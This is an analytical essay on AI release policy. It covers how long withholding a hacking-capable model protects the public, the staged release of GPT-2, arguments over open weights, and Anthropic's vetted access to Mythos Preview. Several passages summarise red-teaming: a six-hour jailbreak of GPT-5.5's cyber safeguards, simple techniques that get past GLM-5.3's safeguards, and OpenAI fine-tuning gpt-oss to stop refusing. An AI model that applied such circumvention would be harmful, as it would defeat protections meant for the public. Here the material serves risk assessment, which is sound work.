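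In September, Anthropic concluded that the second window had closed. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and pointed to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which CAISI had assessed on 17 September. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open competitors, and other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview but did not fully match it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. Six to seven months before mid-September was February or March, just before Mythos Preview.

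Z.ai's own scores also suggest that GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview at exploit development. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, which is only modestly stronger than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Baptista and Chen reported closer scores on CyberGym, a test of identifying and confirming flaws, with GLM-5.3 at 84.5% and Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, so near-equal scores on it are weak evidence of equal skill.

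The table shows how much the answer depends on the comparator.

| What counts as getting the ability elsewhere | Model | Date | Window from 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded public model with equal scores in AISI's first comparison | GPT-5.5 | By 30 April | At most 23 days |
| Guarded public models that complete the network simulation at least six times in ten | Leading closed models in the UK AISI / CAISI assessment | By 23 July | At most 3.5 months |
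| Downloadable model that completes the simulation at least once | Kimi K3 | Late July | About 3.5 months |
| Downloadable model that Anthropic considers similarly capable | GLM-5.3 | By 17 September | At most 5.5 months |
| Downloadable model with equal exploit-development scores | GLM-5.3 fell short | After September | More than 5 months |

More recent figures, which cover general ability, suggest a shorter lag. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag is therefore shortest on release day and grows until a better open-weight model comes out.

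General ability can also be a poor guide to cyber ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before publishing it. A developer that used the 64-day figure to estimate a window for cyberattacks would probably make the window too short.

The choice of comparator changes how dangerous a model has to be before a delay is worthwhile. This example uses the two months from 7 April 2026 until Anthropic released the guarded Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with the same invented cost to users of $30 million a month. If GPT-5.5 was a full substitute from 30 April, the window covered only three weeks of the delay, and misuse would have had to cost at least $80 million a month to justify it. If only downloadable weights count as substitutes, the window covered both months and the threshold falls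 to $30 million a month. If GPT-5.5's safeguards kept half of its ability from attackers, the threshold is about $44 million a month.

### Equal scores without equal access

Which of these figures is closest depends on how well safeguards work. Test scores don't measure this, because evaluators usually test for the most a model can do. For the Kimi K3 assessment, the two institutes switched off the safeguards on the American models, which members of the public can't do. OpenAI put strict limits on the public version of GPT-5.5 and offered a less restricted one to vetted defenders. So when GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in April, that did not necessarily mean ordinary ChatGPT users had gained the capabilities Anthropic was withholding.

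But safeguards can fail. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its protections, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Six hours of expert work would hardly slow a government hacking unit but would be a serious obstacle to a novice. The value of s therefore depends on the attacker, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to name the attacker first.

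Open-weight models offer less protection. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on the guarded Claude models. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, but the government testers got similar results. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of open-weight models, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting the attacks in the joint assessment.

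A model can also become dangerous before its test scores catch up. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. Attackers can afford more attempts with a cheaper model. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did, twenty independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. Unlike the simulation, real networks may have alarms and people watching them, so repeated failures would often give an attacker away. But those failures might go unnoticed on a poorly defended network, so a delay may stop protecting those victims months earlier than the test scores suggest.

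### The rising baseline

Judging releases by their marginal risk has a weakness when many developers do it in turn. Suppose every company considers a release acceptable if it adds less than $10 million a month to the expected harm from what is already available. If twelve releases over a year each add $8 million a month, every release passes the test, but by the end of the year the public faces an extra $96 million of expected harm a month.

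Three open-weight models released within about four months show something like this staircase. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, and Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3. Moonshot could truthfully have described Kimi K3 as only eight points better than a model anyone could already download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts comparison with existing tools as a way to isolate marginal risk, but warns that a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm may follow, partly because users can later modify the model. It recommends explicit triggers for reassessing the difference.

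Developers can also make a capability gain look small by choosing the wrong baseline. On AISI's expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 2.8 points higher than Mythos Preview but 19 points higher than GPT-5.4. Hardly anyone could use Mythos Preview at the time, so the 19-point difference better measures what OpenAI's release added for the public. If developers counted restricted models as already available, a company that restricted its model out of caution would give other developers a reason to release theirs.

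Marginal risk is still the right measure for a single delay. If an attacker can already download an equivalent model, one company's restraint won't stop the attack, however high the total risk has become. But a company can also compare each new model with the tools that were available on a fixed date, such as the start of the year, and assess its own successive releases as one large step. It should also ask how much its launches have helped rivals catch up, by showing them what is possible or by supplying answers they can train on, since some of the capability now available elsewhere may exist because of what the company released last year.

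## Releasing in stages: GPT-2

A developer that decides to wait doesn't have to hold back everything. In a *staged release*, it publishes a model in planned steps and looks for harm between them, so it can change or stop the next step based on what it learns. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2 in 2019. The release is still a useful example because OpenAI explained its reasons at every step, which few developers have done since, though the model itself is outdated. GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, whereas OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company was using by July 2026 that could work through difficult, open-ended problems over long periods.

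### A plan that came after the announcement

GPT-2 predicted the next word in a text. OpenAI trained it on about 8 million web pages, and the full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could continue the text in the style of a news story or a product review. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. In February it published a research paper and a version less than a tenth of the full size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

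OpenAI knew that some outsiders could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

In February, OpenAI gave no release schedule and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second size and began sharing the two largest privately with partners in AI and security. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a change of position. So OpenAI worked out much of the procedure after it had withheld the model.

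| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | Main grounds OpenAI gave for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Lets researchers experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | 50% | No malicious use found, and several useful applications |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Text only slightly more convincing than the previous size; no strong evidence of misuse |

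### What OpenAI did between the stages

By August, four research organisations were studying the model under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell University tested how readers reacted to the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the text after someone had trained the model further on a specialised subject.

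OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers in Cornell's research judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the figure reflects GPT-2's output after human selection. In a later Cornell survey, the full model scored 6.91 on a ten-point credibility scale, the August model 6.72 and the May model 6.07.

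OpenAI treated the small gain from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish the full model, which is another example of the rising baseline. The gain over the May model was 0.84, more than four times as large, but most of it came from a version that OpenAI had already released.

Detection went less well. OpenAI estimated in August that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and found that current methods reached only the low to mid 90s. In November it published a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose one article in 100 on a website is machine-written, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. Among 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 human-written ones, so more than four-fifths of the flagged articles would be human-written. OpenAI concluded that a detector should be combined with human judgement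 and information about where a text came from. It released the detector for researchers to study, while admitting that adversaries could use it to practise evading detection.

The Middlebury researchers trained versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. They showed that extremists could do this, though not that any had. OpenAI's own monitoring found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is fairly weak reassurance, because people were running the published versions on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see what they generated. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

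These findings did not stop any stage of the release. In August OpenAI released a model twice the size of the previous one, and wrote in the same announcement that the credibility results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

### Two students and a larger model

For a few months, other developers held back too. Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the largest versions of Grover, a similar system. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched what was already public. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it knew of no public release at full size.

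That restraint depended on every group continuing to agree, the situation Bostrom and colleagues describe in the unilateralist's curse. It ended the same month, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, put online the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy they had trained. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues explain that they adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data from the same kind of Reddit links. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. On most tests of how well a model predicts text, their copy scored about as well as OpenAI's original.

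Not every copy was this good. Connor Leahy, who built one and decided not to release it, admitted in *Addendum* that he had let his training and test data mix and that his published measurements were unreliable. A developer should therefore test a rival's copy before concluding that its own protected window has closed. The Brown model probably closed that window for GPT-2, about six months after the first release in February.

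Others published still larger models that autumn, and the chip company NVIDIA had already trained one with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI kept to its plan and released the full GPT-2 in November, saying it wanted to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". By the formula for the value of waiting, the last two months or so did little to prevent misuse, because anyone could download a near-equivalent, but they still delayed researchers who wanted the original.

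Staging by size works only until outsiders can train the largest version themselves, because the developer then no longer decides which size the public has. The cost of training also falls quickly. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, estimated in a 2024 retrospective that training GPT-2 would by then cost about $250. Willison (2024) noted that the smallest version took 90 minutes and $20 to train.

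The delay may even have hastened the copying. Clark suspects that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it, because some wanted to prove the company wrong. The students' account fits this, since they said they built their model because OpenAI refused to release its largest one. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports new interest in their dataset once chatbots became popular.

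### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

VentureBeat reported that some researchers, including François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the exercise a publicity stunt, adding that outsiders could not fully verify the results. OpenAI fed the suspicion by letting a few news outlets try a demonstration version, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI's motives are hard to establish now. From May, though, anyone could examine a large collection of text generated by all four sizes of the model, so sceptics could at least judge how well the full model wrote.

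Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, objected that secrecy was the wrong defence. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Society may have to restrict access to a virus, but people learn to distrust photographs once they know how easily anyone can alter them. Zhang therefore wanted GPT-2's abilities to be as widely known as possible. He also doubted that the model was dangerous yet. One of OpenAI's showcase stories contradicts itself by having scientists name a species of unicorn after its distinctive horn, then describing the animals as four-horned in the next sentence.

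Zhang's argument works better for fake news than for spam, which causes trouble through volume even when nobody believes it. OpenAI could also warn the public about GPT-2 without publishing the weights, as the press coverage showed. His argument about research was stronger. He pointed out that scientists build on one another's published models and need them to check surprising claims, and he feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy. Secrecy did become normal, though commercial motives may explain this better than GPT-2's example. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date, but it never quite did, and even in August it promised the full model only "in a few months".

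Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI later found that detectors trained on text from larger models were more accurate, which partly supports his argument. But OpenAI had already published samples from the full model in May, so researchers could start working on countermeasures without the weights.

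The feared harms did not appear in 2019. Looking back, Clark wrote that everything on OpenAI's list eventually happened, but mostly with far better models released much later. The most disruptive use he could identify was low-grade content produced to make money online, which OpenAI had not predicted. He also regretted that the company had not run an experiment for each misuse it warned about. He thought the study of fake news articles had helped, but no comparable study supported the warning about impersonation.

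OpenAI's defenders answered that the practice was valuable. In August 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them if none existed. Some doubters partly agreed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

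A developer can reasonably delay a model that is probably harmless to practice for releasing a dangerous one, since mistakes will do less harm. But the need for practice doesn't justify alarming claims about the model, and the delay slows the work of researchers who have to wait for it. OpenAI said from the start that the staged release was an experiment, though its warnings got more attention.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" from a time when the company expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work) to arrive in a sudden jump. OpenAI now prefers iterative deployment, releasing systems and learning from how people use them. According to Nolan, Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, objected that nobody had based it on expecting such a jump, and that releasing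 the model in steps was an early form of iterative deployment. The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's stated worries were ordinary ones such as spam and fake news, although the steps came only in May.

### Designing the stages

A developer planning a staged release has to decide what will change between stages. OpenAI changed the model's size, which has the advantage of giving the public the weaker versions first. But a small model is useful as a warning only if the larger one is similar and just somewhat better. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that some new systems may differ too much from their predecessors. A developer can instead widen the group of users, as Anthropic later did with Mythos Preview, or hold back a single function, as OpenAI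 did with voice cloning. It can also offer a model on its own servers before publishing the weights. According to Solaiman, Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

A stage is useful only if someone is doing research during it, so its length should depend on what the developer hopes to learn. OpenAI left roughly three months between releases. Solaiman found no standard interval and notes that substantial research on social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. If a study could change the decision, the stage should last until the results arrive, unless a rival's release removes the reason to wait.

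Deciding in advance what would stop the next stage is harder. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model might change its plan, but it didn't say how serious either would have to be. Without a threshold, a developer can justify going ahead after almost any result. Defining the threshold too narrowly is also a mistake, because it could miss unexpected kinds of misuse. After two years of offering later models through its API, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most.

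OpenAI did stop a stage in 2026, pausing access to the long-running model after limited internal use revealed failures that its existing tests had missed. It restored limited access after building new tests and adding monitoring that follows a whole sequence of the model's actions. OpenAI could pause access because it still controlled the model. With GPT-2, a bad result in September could have led OpenAI to stop the November release, but the company could not have recalled the version it published in August.

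The developer also has to choose who tests the model for risks. OpenAI picked its own partners, and outside testers who depend on a company for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access, both to remove that pressure and to include people who would try uses the developer hadn't considered. OpenAI's four partners in 2019 studied reader responses, extremist misuse, bias and detection. OpenAI asked none of them to find out how cheaply an outsider could copy the model, and learned this from two students who weren't among its partners.

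## Deciding whether to publish the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, it cannot undo that release and can only stop later ones. Publishing weights therefore requires stronger evidence than opening an API, which the developer can later close.

### Why publication is final

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies or rely on its safeguards. It also can't see how people use the model, so it may learn of a problem only when victims report one. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the growing hacking ability of open-weight models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

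A rough calculation shows the value of being able to withdraw a model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new model has a 10% chance of having an unforeseen dangerous use that would cost the public $100 million a month. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer notices and blocks the use after a month, so the expected harm is $10 million. If the weights are public, the harm continues until defenders catch up, say after two years, so the expected harm is $240 million. To justify the added risk, publishing the weights would have to bring $230 million more in benefits than offering the model through an API.

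That figure shrinks if somebody else is about to publish an equivalent model. If a rival would do so in six months anyway, the first company's decision adds only six months of exposure. The expected harm is then $60 million, and keeping the weights private saves $50 million. So irreversibility matters most for a model that is well ahead of anything people can already download. But a developer has to guess how soon a rival will publish, and it can correct a wrong guess only if it has kept the weights private.

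One reply from supporters of open weights is that closed models are less controllable than they look, because thieves can steal the weights and users can get around the safeguards. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) rejects the idea that open-weight systems are inherently less secure. The weaknesses of closed models are a good reason not to assume an API is safe, but publishing the weights makes them available to everyone, while a closed model's weights may never leak.

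Another reply is that the largest models are hard to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people who want to use the model will need a hosting company, which could watch for abuse. That would stop some amateurs, but criminal groups and governments can rent or buy servers.

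The best reply is that permanence also protects users. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026 to comply with a government order, its customers lost access the same day. Nobody could have cut off a hospital or university running a downloaded model on its own machines.

### The case for publishing

On 24 July, soon after that shutdown, 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Moonshot's recent launch of Kimi K3 prompted the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, according to Willison's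 *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that the benefits are worth it. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can adapt a model to their own data and don't depend on one supplier. Defenders get tools comparable to attackers', and many separate teams can look for a model's faults. The signatories warn that if everyone relied on a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure.

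It is hard to dispute that publishing the weights helps research. Scientists who have the weights can examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, while those who use an API need the company's permission and may lose access when the company retires the model. But this justifies giving everyone the weights only if giving them just to researchers doesn't work.

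Publishing a model's weights spreads power only to a point. Many more people can use and alter the model, but few of them could train its successor. The rest still depend on the handful of companies with enough chips to do that, and any of those companies can stop publishing.

The claim about resilience is the most disputed. Dario Amodei, replying for Anthropic three days later, agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

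The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. In software, a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and then repair it, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A city has no comparable way to make its residents immune to a pathogen within a week. A developer should therefore ask whether attackers or defenders benefit more from each dangerous ability, and the answer may differ between hacking and biology for the same model.

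Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run downloaded models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that closed laboratories gain when regulators scrutinise open models. OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models that week, before it signed the letter.

These positions are closer than the quarrel suggested, since Amodei also opposes a ban. They differ mainly on timing. The signatories favour rigorous evaluation but want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei has the better argument here, because a developer can't withdraw weights after publishing them, even if someone later demonstrates harm. But the letter is about what governments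 should forbid, so a company can agree with all of it and still decide that a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

### Stable Diffusion and the LLaMA leak

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which produced pictures from written descriptions. The company admitted a small group of users and put everyone else on a waiting list, mainly to prevent fake pictures of real people and sexual or violent images while it learned how people would use the system. In July it began inviting a million people from the list.

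On 22 August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator that could run on a home computer with a good graphics card. The licence prohibited various harmful uses, but the company had no way to enforce it on private machines. OpenAI dropped its waiting list on 28 September, just under six months after the announcement, and credited better filters and monitoring. Competition may have hurried the decision, though OpenAI had started widening access before Stable Diffusion came out.

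OpenAI's restriction kept DALL-E 2's users from making certain images, and its filters continued to do so after the waiting list ended, but neither could affect what people made with Stable Diffusion. The protection lasted about four and a half months, until people could use an image generator without a company's supervision. Fake sexual images of real people became a lasting problem, and this was the case in which Kapoor and colleagues found that open models had clearly added to the danger.

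Meta tried a compromise in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models of up to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, under a licence that barred commercial use. Meta wanted to prevent misuse while helping scientists who couldn't afford to train such a model. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but they had already spread widely.

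Vetting works differently for weights than for a hosted model, because each approved person receives something they can copy. If 500 people have the weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is above 99%. With 20 people it is 18%. A developer that wants to share weights privately should therefore keep the group very small, or keep the weights on its own computers and let researchers work with them there.

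The release did help research. Within three weeks of the announcement, a Stanford team had turned the smallest LLaMA model into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. The restriction on access lasted a week before the weights leaked. Meta gave up the policy five months later, in July 2023, when it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for commercial as well as research use. LLaMA was much weaker than the models of 2026, so its leak is better evidence of how fast weights spread than of how much damage they can do.

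### OpenAI attacks its own model

In March 2025 OpenAI announced that it would publish the weights of a large language model for the first time since GPT-2. It then postponed the release twice. The first delay, in June, was related to the product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the researchers had achieved something unexpected and needed more time. In July, days before the new launch date, he announced a further delay for safety tests and said the company could not pull the weights back once they were out. The safety delay lasted about three weeks, and OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

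Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the published version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this was the wrong test, because a determined attacker would alter the model first. They set out to build the most dangerous version they could and test that instead, which was more cautious than the usual practice at the time.

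OpenAI researchers considered an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained private copies of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, and refusals fell almost to zero with no loss of general ability. Then they trained one copy, with access to the web, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level, and, for biology, with open-weight models from three Chinese developers.

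The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's four internal tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

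The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. Every version scored below o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching downloaded source code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay hidden in a live network probably couldn't.

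When the model failed, it was usually because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, and seldom because it lacked specialist knowledge. This suggested that models would get better at hacking as they got better at long tasks of any kind, and by 2026 their hacking had improved.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. The researchers judged that publishing the weights might slightly increase the biological ability available to the public, but would not greatly advance it. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

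The study could be wrong in either direction. The researchers probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training. But their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, and they acknowledged that an attacker might gain more by restoring material that OpenAI had filtered out. Later attackers will also have the same weights and better methods than OpenAI had in 2025. The margin for error in biology wasn't large, because in July OpenAI had treated another product, ChatGPT agent, as High.

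### Moonshot removes some of the hacking data

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it. During development, the company had noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage of training, when the model learns by trial and error. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

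Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test covered recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published one solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

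The unfiltered version therefore scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and filtering removed about a sixth of that gain. Filtering may have reduced ability somewhat more than this suggests, because the unfiltered version's score of 90.5% left little room to go higher. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Still, the filtered version can exploit about four out of five recent flaws, which makes it a capable hacking tool.

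Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026). The company argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But those closed models have safeguards, so they are a poor measure of what an attacker could already get.

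Moonshot's figures support a better argument. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro scored lower, but would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash without the filtering. If the test is fair, the filtering kept Moonshot from releasing a model better at hacking than what anyone could already download. It did not reduce the hacking ability already available, and the next developer can now compare its model with two strong open models.

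Moonshot offered the model through its apps and API from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, the date it had promised at launch. The effect of the reduced training doesn't expire, because every downloaded copy has the same gaps. But the 81% figure is for the model as Moonshot published it, and somebody could train a copy on the kind of material Moonshot left out. OpenAI's study was designed to measure that possibility, unlike the comparison between Moonshot's two versions.

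### Choosing a remedy

A developer that wants to publish has four main ways to reduce the danger.

| Remedy | When the developer has to begin | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Any time before publication | Gives defenders time to prepare | Stops helping once equivalent weights are available elsewhere |
| Worst-case testing | When the model is nearly finished | Shows what an attacker could make of it | Measures the danger without reducing it |
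| Filtering the training data | Before the relevant training | Weakens the ability in every copy | General skills or new training can fill the gap |
| Publishing a weaker model | Before or after training | Keeps the strongest abilities on the developer's servers | The weaker model may still be dangerous |

Testing should come first, because its results show whether the other measures are necessary. Testing only the published version isn't enough, since attackers can modify it. OpenAI's study required time and expert staff, but a company that can train a frontier model can provide both.

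The evidence on filtering is mixed. The *Singapore Consensus* rated careful filtering as the safeguard that is hardest to remove. Moonshot's cuts had a measurable but limited effect. OpenAI roughly halved several of its biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. This result doesn't show that thorough filtering fails, because halving the data on a subject is much weaker than removing it, and the two models differed in other ways.

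Filtering training data probably works best when the danger depends on specific facts that a model can't infer. It probably works less well against hacking, which depends heavily on general programming skill that developers want to keep. Web access also weakens filtering, because a model can look up some of what its training left out. Developers can't easily filter the data after training, so they need to decide before training whether they might publish the weights.

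A delay is most useful if the developer offers the model on its own servers in the meantime and watches for misuse while it can still respond. Moonshot did this for 12 days, which is too short for most research on misuse.

Publishing a weaker model is the most dependable of the four options if the model is clearly weaker at the dangerous task and not just in general. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, releasing the stronger GPT-5 as a closed product two days later. The drawback is that outside researchers can't study the most capable systems, and customers can't run the best model themselves.

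None of these remedies will be enough if even modest models become dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level, and that a series of releases could get there in small steps. They thought developers would then need new techniques, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks. Amodei pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules. Until such a technique withstands an attacker with the resources OpenAI assumed, a developer whose worst-case tests reveal a severe new danger should keep the weights private.

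## Limiting access to vetted users: Claude Mythos Preview

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can still let selected outsiders use the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, so that companies could fix their software before attackers had an equally good tool. Sixty-three days later, it released a similar model to the public with safeguards. Anthropic explained both decisions in detail and reported some of the results in numbers, so outsiders can follow this case more closely than most.

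### Who got the model and why

On 7 April, Anthropic published its first system card for a model it did not intend to sell generally. It also announced Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model in defensive cybersecurity. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for these users and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

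Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. Within a few weeks, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and worked out how to exploit many of them without human help. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and some of them might release theirs carelessly, so it wanted to give defenders a head start.

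Other dangers mattered less to the decision. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would stay low even after a general release, though it was quite uncertain.

In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi contrasted the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. OpenAI withheld that model because it didn't know what easily generated machine-written text would do, whereas Anthropic could name the attacks it feared. Outsiders could also check some of Anthropic's evidence, because the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had already patched the flaws it described.

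Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted all its customers to have models of that class eventually. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to refine them on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. It gave no date for a wider release and did not say how well the safeguards had to work or who would judge them.

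### Many flaws, few repairs

In a progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

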